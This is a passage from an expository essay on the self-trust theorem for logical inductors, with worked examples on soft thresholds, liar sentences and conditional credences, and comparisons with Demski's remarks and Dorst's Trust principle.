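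Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a bundle of goods and a weight that is 1 if the inductor will clearly value the bundle at more than 70 cents on day m, and 0 if it won't. Dividing both sides by the expected weight turns them into conditional expectations. If the inductor supposes that it will value the bundle at more than 70 cents, its current estimate of the bundle's value about equals the estimate it expects to have later.

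The theorem would give strong self-trust if the weight could test for one exact credence, but it covers only continuous weights, and such a test jumps from 0 to 1 and back at a single point. To see how strong self-trust would follow, let V_n be the truth value of X_n, and let the weight be 1 if P_m(X_n) is exactly 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The left side would then be the inductor's credence that X_n is true and that its later credence in X_n will be 0.8. The right side would be 0.8 times its credence that its later credence will be 0.8. Dividing both sides by that last credence would give P_n(X_n given P_m(X_n) = 0.8) ≈ 0.8.

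The theorem does cover an approximate version, which uses a weight that is 0 for later credences up to 0.79, rises to 1 at 0.8, and falls back to 0 at 0.81. The weight is positive only when the later credence is between 0.79 and 0.81, so the right side is between 0.79 and 0.81 times the expected weight. By the theorem, the left side approaches the same range. Conditional on its later credence being roughly 0.8, in the sense given by this weight, the inductor's credence today is therefore roughly 0.8 too, provided that the expected weight doesn't shrink to zero. The weight can be positive on a narrower range around 0.8, but not at 0.8 alone.

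### A threshold with a slope

The fourth theorem, Self-Trust, replaces the peak with a soft threshold. For a cut-off p and a width δ greater than zero, the soft threshold Ind_δ(x > p) is

- 0 if x ≤ p,
- (x − p)/δ if p < x ≤ p + δ,
- 1 if x > p + δ.

With a cut-off of 0.8 and a width of 0.05, a credence of 0.8 or less gets a weight of 0, because the slope lies entirely above the cut-off. A credence of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and a credence of 0.84 gets 0.8. Any credence of 0.85 or more gets a weight of 1.

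Let T_n be the truth value of X_n, and let S_m be the soft threshold applied to the later credence, Ind_δ(P_m(X_n) > p). The theorem is then

E_n(T_n × S_m) ≳ p × E_n(S_m).

If S_m were a yes-or-no test, the left side would be the credence that X_n is true and the later credence will pass the test, and the expected value on the right would be the credence that it will pass. Dividing the left side by that expected value would give threshold trust, meaning that the inductor's credence in X_n today, conditional on its later credence being above p, is at least about p. Because S_m is a soft threshold, later credences on its slope count only partly as meeting that condition.

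The inequality follows from the third theorem in three steps:

1. Use the truth value T_n as the quantity and S_m as the weight. S_m is a permissible weight because it changes continuously with the later credence. The third theorem gives E_n(T_n × S_m) ≈ E_n(E_m(T_n) × S_m).
2. The later expected value of a truth value is approximately the later credence, so the right side is approximately E_n(P_m(X_n) × S_m).
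3. If S_m is above zero, P_m(X_n) is above p. If S_m is zero, both P_m(X_n) × S_m and p × S_m are zero. So the first product is never smaller than the second, and in the long run its expected value can't be smaller either, except by an amount that shrinks to zero.

Suppose the inductor thinks its later credence in some claim is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.8. The soft threshold is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 0.5 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. By the first two steps, the left side is about 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The third step turns the equation into an inequality by replacing the later credence of 0.9 with the lower cut-off of 0.8, which reduces 0.45 to 0.4.

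Garrabrant and colleagues prove the fourth theorem directly instead of deriving it from the third, but they use the same tools in a different order. They establish the inequality on day m, when the inductor can calculate both its credence and the soft threshold, and then transfer it to day n using Preemptive Learning. Their version also allows the cut-off to vary from day to day, and even to depend on the inductor's prices. The width can vary too, and may shrink towards zero, as 1/n does, as long as it is always positive and efficiently computable.

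Applying the theorem to the negation of X_n gives a matching upper limit. If the inductor supposes that its later credence in X_n will be below some cut-off, again a sloped one, its current credence in X_n is at most about that cut-off.

### The liar sentence at two cut-offs

Let L_n be the sentence that the inductor's credence in L_n on day m will be below 0.5, and suppose that on day n the inductor thinks this credence is equally likely to be 0.499 or 0.501. As in the tenant's case, its credence in L_n today is then 0.5. With a width of 0.05, the two sides of the inequality are as follows:

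| Cut-off | Test | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | soft | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | yes-or-no | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | soft | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | soft | 0 | 0 |

At a cut-off of 0.4, both possible later credences are well beyond the slope, so the soft threshold is certain to be 1. The left side is then the inductor's credence in L_n, which is 0.5 and so exceeds 0.4.

The later credence passes a yes-or-no test with a cut-off of 0.5 only if it is 0.501. In that case L_n is false, so the left side of the inequality is 0. The probability that the later credence will pass is 0.5, so the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Threshold trust requires the left side to be at least as large as the right, so it fails.

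The soft threshold gives a credence of 0.501 a value of only 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, so the right side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.005. The left side is still 0, so it falls short by 0.005. The sign ≳ permits a shortfall that shrinks to zero, and this one does as the later credence gets closer to 0.5. If the two possible values were 0.4999 and 0.5001, the right side would be only 0.0005.

Shrinking the width makes the theorem more demanding. If the width were only 0.001, a later credence of 0.501 would count in full and the right side would be 0.25 again. But the theorem holds for every efficiently computable list of widths, including lists that shrink to zero. The inductor must therefore expect that if its later credence in L_n is above 0.5, the excess will be tiny even compared with those widths. This agrees with the Paradox Resistance theorem about credences on the same day.

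The blurred equation also holds for L_n. For example, a weight that rises linearly from 0 at 0.45 to 1 at 0.5 and falls linearly back to 0 at 0.55 is 0.98 at both 0.499 and 0.501. L_n is true only when the later credence is 0.499, which has probability 0.5, so the left side is 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49. The average later credence is also 0.5, so the right side is 0.49 too. A continuous weight has nearly the same value at two credences this close together, so it can't pick out the cases in which L_n is false.

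### Why the weaker statement is the better one

Garrabrant and colleagues call the version with soft thresholds "slightly weaker" than threshold trust and "more desirable". They describe the version with a sharp cut-off as undesirable, "not to mention false". It is false because the inductor's credence that its later credence in L_n will be at least 0.5 need not go to zero, but its credence that this will happen and that L_n is also true does go to zero.

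Building a reasoner that satisfied the sharp version would also not help. It would have to either keep some credence in the combined claim after learning how to refute it, or be certain of L_n today while expecting to doubt it later, which violates the martingale property.

On their reading, the theorem gives a logical inductor a kind of trust in its future beliefs that suits most claims. Conditional on later being more than 95% sure of a claim, the inductor assigns it a probability of at least about 0.95, even if it now considers the claim improbable. But the inductor can also expect to do better than its later self when that later self faces a paradox. Conditional on its later credence in L_n being exactly 0.5, it is almost certain that L_n is false, while its later self will be undecided.

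The inductor can do better on day n without any special insight in this case, because the supposition gives it the exact value of a credence that its later self will know only approximately. Elga's New Reflection allows for this difference by letting the later self make the same supposition. On day m, the inductor can also refute the combination of L_n with a credence of exactly 0.5 in L_n, so it would reject L_n on that supposition.

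## What the weaker condition guarantees and what it leaves out

The self-trust theorem gives only a lower bound. If a logical inductor supposes that its later credence in a claim will be above 0.69, its present credence on that supposition must be at least about 0.69, but it could be 0.8 or 1. Applying the theorem on conditional updates to a narrow range of later credences gives a result much closer to the original equation.

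### A band instead of an exact value

Suppose that by day m a logical inductor will have time for a rough check of X_n, the nth claim on a list, but not for the full calculation. One claim in five passes the check, and 70% of those are true, compared with 10% of the claims that fail. On day n the inductor can't predict which claims will pass, so its credence in X_n is about 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. By day m its credence will be about 0.7 if X_n passed the check and about 0.1 if it failed.

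A soft band can stand in for the supposition that P_m(X_n) is exactly 0.7. Let the weight B_m be 0 if the later credence is 0.69 or less, rise steadily to 1 at 0.695, stay at 1 up to 0.705, and fall back to 0 at 0.71. With T_n again as the truth value of X_n, the theorem gives

E_n(T_n × B_m) ≈ E_n(P_m(X_n) × B_m).

Since B_m is positive only between 0.69 and 0.71, the product on the right lies between 0.69 × B_m and 0.71 × B_m. Let b be the expected value of B_m on day n, which is roughly the probability that the later credence will fall in the band. Let e be the total of that day's approximation errors. Then

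0.69 × b − e ≤ E_n(T_n × B_m) ≤ 0.71 × b + e.

Dividing the middle term by b gives the inductor's present credence in X_n on the supposition that its later credence will be in the band. This conditional credence lies between 0.69 − e/b and 0.71 + e/b. In the example, b is about 0.2, so e/b is about five times e. As n grows, e shrinks to zero, and so does e/b if b stays above some fixed positive number, which can be small. In the long run, the conditional credence is therefore between 0.69 and 0.71.

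Supposing that the future credence lies between 0.699 and 0.701 would confine the present credence to the same narrow range. So a logical inductor satisfies van Fraassen's equation to within any tolerance above zero, as long as the supposition keeps a reasonable probability.

### When the band is improbable

If b shrinks towards zero, dividing by it can magnify a tiny error. Suppose that e is 0.001:

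| Expected weight of the band (b) | e/b | Limits on present credence, given the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.685 to 0.715 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 1 | none |

The theorem guarantees that e approaches zero, but not that it does so faster than b. Garrabrant and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem with a small denominator. An inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works for the sentences A and B might, on day 17, have credence 0.12 in "A and B" but only 0.01 in B. Dividing the first by the second would give a credence of 12 in A given B, so their definition caps conditional credences at 1.

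Traders don't correct these errors because they can gain too little from them. Suppose the conditional credence is always wrong by 0.3, but on day n the probability that the later credence falls in the band is only 1/n². A bet that stands only if it does is mispriced by 30 cents on day 1, 7.5 cents on day 2 and 0.3 cents on day 10. A trader who makes one such bet every day forever can expect to gain less than 50 cents in total. She could raise her stakes, but then her possible losses would have no limit, so she wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

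This gap in the guarantee is why the liar sentence does not violate it. Let K_n be a liar sentence with its threshold inside the band, so that K_n is true if and only if P_m(K_n) is below 0.7. The later credence in K_n will be very close to 0.7, and the inductor learns to expect this. It therefore assigns a probability near 1 to the later credence falling between 0.69 and 0.71. Conditional on that, its present credence in K_n is about 0.7, as it would be for any other claim.

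In a soft band that lies entirely above the threshold, between 0.7 and 0.71, K_n is always false, so the left side of the theorem goes to zero, while the right side is at least 0.7 × b. If b stayed at 0.2, the two sides would differ by at least 0.14 every day, which the theorem rules out, so b must also go to zero. In a soft band just below the threshold, K_n is always true, so the left side is b and the right side is at most 0.7 × b. The two sides can agree in the long run only if b again goes to zero. The inductor becomes almost certain that its later credence won't be noticeably on either side of 0.7, so the guarantee no longer covers the suppositions on which K_n would violate it.

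A band with sharp edges offers no such protection. The inductor's credence that P_m(K_n) will be at least 0.7 stays at about 0.3, and given that, its credence in K_n is 0. But for most claims a sharp band does little harm. Suppose the later credence has a 0.2 chance of falling between 0.69 and 0.71, and only a 0.002 chance of falling very close to either edge. The sharp and soft bands then disagree about at most 1% of the cases, and the present credence, given that the later one falls in the sharp band, is between about 0.683 and 0.713. Sharp edges matter for K_n because its later credence is almost certain to be very close to 0.7.

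### Leaving a decision to the later self

The theorem on conditional updates also yields an approximate version of Good's result about free information. Suppose two options are each worth between zero and one dollar, and the inductor can choose between them today or wait until day m. If it waits, it will take whichever option it then estimates to be worth more, unless the two estimates are within a cent. In that case it will divide its stake between the options, shifting gradually from one to the other as the estimates change.

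Because the stakes change continuously, they are permissible weights. The inductor's present estimate of what its later self will get is therefore about equal to the estimate it expects its later self to have. By the later self's own estimate, dividing the stake gets it at most a cent less than taking the better option outright. The expected value of the higher later estimate is at least as high as each option's expected later estimate, which is about equal to today's estimate for that option. So in the long run the inductor expects to do at least as well by waiting, to within a cent.

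The gradual shift matters for the liar sentence with threshold 0.5. Suppose the later self may buy or sell one ticket on L_n for 50 cents. If its credence is 0.501, it buys, but L_n is then false and it loses 50 cents. If its credence is 0.499, it sells, but L_n is then true and it also loses 50 cents. The inductor can predict this loss on day n and would rather not let its later self bet. If the later self instead trades nothing at 0.5 and increases the trade linearly to a whole ticket at 0.55 or 0.45, it trades only a fiftieth of a ticket in either case and loses one cent.

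### No date and no single claim

All of these results describe the long run, and none gives a date by which it takes hold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for one closely related question no program could supply such a date. Suppose a program could take any sentence and margin and name a day such that, if the sentence is a theorem, the inductor's credence in it always stays within that margin of 1 after that day. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof, and the other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program named for that margin, on which the credence is not within the margin of 1. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the credence settles somewhere below 1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. But no program can tell theorems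 from non-theorems in any consistent theory strong enough to describe computations, so the supposed program can't exist.

That proof is about credences in theorems, so self-trust might still arrive promptly for some lists of claims, but the criterion doesn't guarantee it. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if somebody overwrites its credences on finitely many days, so it could violate the self-trust inequality as badly as possible for its first million days and still satisfy every theorem about logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that an inductor may sometimes jump to conclusions, for example by becoming completely certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, though it always corrects such errors later.

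The theorems also cover only lists that an efficient program can write out. Suppose a critic makes a list by choosing, for each day, the claim on which that day's credences violate self-trust most. To find those claims, she would have to run the inductor's own program, which is far too slow to count as efficient. The theorems therefore don't apply to her list, and the inductor could violate self-trust on every item.

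Someone who cares about only one claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can apply the theorem to a list that repeats that claim forever. She then knows that the inductor's credence in the conjecture will eventually come close to the credence it expects to have later, but she doesn't know whether the two are close yet. She also has no way to tell the inductor to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, a shortcoming that Garrabrant and colleagues list among their open problems.

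The tenant with her lease is in much the same position. She has one question and one evening to consider it, so a theorem about endless lists can't establish whether she should trust what she will think in the morning.

### Trusting oneself and being right

Even the exact equation doesn't ensure that a person's later credences are any good. Demski gives the example of a Bayesian who is certain that a coin lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time, when in fact it is fair. She starts with credence 0.5 in each possibility and conditionalises on every toss, so she satisfies strong self-trust. If the coin lands heads, her credence that it favours heads rises from 0.5 to 2/3, and if it then lands tails, her credence returns to 0.5. As the tosses continue, the numbers of heads and tails keep drawing level, so her credence never stops returning to 0.5 and leaving it. Yet she is always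 sure that it will settle down, because she has ruled out a fair coin.

A logical inductor's credence in any fixed sentence converges. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the true answers to a list of questions can be calculated soon enough, the average difference between the inductor's estimates and those answers shrinks to zero. The same is true of the average over only some of the questions, as long as an efficient rule selects infinitely many of them using the inductor's prices. If the answers can't be calculated soon enough, the average difference keeps returning to values near zero but may move away in between.

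The criterion that makes an inductor trust its later self thus also gives it some justification for that trust. The tenant has no comparable justification for trusting her horoscope.

### The program and the machine

The later self in these theorems is defined mathematically as whatever the inductor's program gives for day m if it runs correctly. Demski points out that an inductor doesn't put the same trust in "whatever the computer I'm running on happens to believe tomorrow", since a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation.

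The difference can be large when a high credence would be surprising. Suppose the inductor's credence in a claim is 0.01. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its program will give the claim 0.99 on day m, and the same chance that a fault will make the screen display 0.99 regardless. Its present credence in the claim should be about 0.99 conditional on P_m being 0.99, but only about 0.5 conditional on the screen displaying 0.99, because a fault is as likely an explanation as a discovery. The case of the tenant made overconfident by a cold tablet has the same structure.

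A reader asked Demski how to separate corrupting influences from good ones, since people learn from books and conversation, and an inductor learns from its source of proofs. The inductor's source of proofs is part of what defines P_m, so if someone slipped a false sentence into the database, the machine would no longer be computing P_m. A person has no such definition and must judge for herself whether a persuasive friend is part of her reasoning or interferes with it.

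Another reader doubted that an inductor has beliefs about itself. It can reason about the program we know to be its own, but it doesn't know that it is that program. On this view, its apparent self-trust is only trust in a program that gives reliable results. Demski agreed that this is a philosophical problem but set it aside. He takes the inductor to be the mathematical object, and its beliefs about itself to be its beliefs about that object.

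### Other inductors and successors

Demski says that two logical inductors need not trust each other, even if one has run for vastly longer. This was in disagreement with a reader of Demski's essay, who suggested that an inductor would trust any other that had run for longer, as one would expect if self-trust were only trust in reliable programs.

His reason concerns undecidable sentences, which the available axioms can neither prove nor refute. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can't settle whether it is consistent (assuming that it is). Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor that learns only from those axioms ends up with a credence strictly between 0 and 1 that they are consistent. One inductor might settle at 0.6 and another at 0.9. No proof will ever show which was closer, so neither has a reason to move towards the other.

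Yet each inductor still trusts its own later credence in the same sentence. If the first inductor's price rose predictably, a trader could profit by buying a ticket from it and selling the ticket back later, even though the ticket never pays out. But the first inductor won't buy the ticket back at the second inductor's price, so the trader can't profit from the difference between the two prices. On questions like this, self-trust guarantees that an inductor's credences fit together over time, but not that they approach the truth.

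Demski thinks two inductors eventually have reason to trust each other on empirical matters, where both get enough feedback. That is plausible, because a trader could profit by betting on the other inductor's forecasts if they came true more often. But he said he was relying on an unpublished theorem, so readers couldn't check the conditions under which it holds.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the kind of self-trust that inductors achieve a subtle subject that deserves its own paper. Demski later took up the related question of whether a reasoner would want to keep reasoning the way it does. He rejects the argument that a reasoner who always does what it judges best could never want to become anything else. One can trust a computation without knowing its result. Someone who doesn't know the factors of a large number may reasonably prefer a program's credences to her own if the program will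 compute the factors, and adopt its credences before she has seen them.

The self-trust theorem doesn't cover such a replacement, because it compares the beliefs of a single program on two different days. An inductor needs some other reason to trust a different program as its replacement, such as that program's good record on questions whose answers became known.

### The same inequality for a different reason

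Dorst's principle, Trust, replaces the same equation with the same kind of inequality, but he is solving a different problem, as one of his examples shows. You and Imani have the same evidence, and one of you has the credences it supports. Imani is certain that she is the one, while you think it equally likely to be either of you. If you learn that the supported credence in "it is Imani" is close to 0.5, you can infer that it is you, so your credence that it is Imani should drop to 0.

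Trust permits this, but a soft band around 0.5 doesn't. Softening the edges further wouldn't change that, because 0.5 is in the middle of the band. Trust allows large doubts about what one should think, but an inductor's doubts about its own credences become vanishingly small, so it can't go on expecting to be in your position. On the later day it will know its own credence to within a tiny margin, and will already have drawn the inference that you could draw only after someone told you which credence was right.

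Dorst's thresholds work only if learning that the credence in a claim is high never counts against that claim, but learning this about the liar sentence refutes it. Replacing the equation with an inequality solves Dorst's problem but not this one, which disappears only when a gradual slope replaces the sharp threshold.

Dorst can use sharp thresholds because in his models a claim is a set of possible situations, and nothing guarantees that any of these sets behaves like a liar sentence. Within those models, Trust applies to every claim and every threshold at once, not only in the long run. Trust is also a principle about what people ought to think, offered for fallible people who may misread their evidence, whereas the self-trust theorem describes what any program that meets the criterion will do.

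Despite these differences, the two inequalities share some consequences. Dorst requires Trust to hold under any further supposition q. Inductors have a matching property. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning an inductor's credences on a given sentence produces another logical inductor, which therefore also trusts its own later credences.

Both inequalities also limit the probability you can give to the claim that you should be, or will be, much more confident than you are. Dorst calculates that if your credence in a claim should be 0.1, your credence that it should be at least 0.9 can be no higher than 1/9. For an inductor with credence 0.1 in X_n, the expected value of T_n × S_m, the truth value times the soft threshold, can't be noticeably above 0.1. The self-trust theorem requires this expected value to be at least about 0.9 times the expected value of S_m. So in the long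 run the inductor can give a probability of at most about 1/9 to its future credence in X_n being clearly above 0.9.
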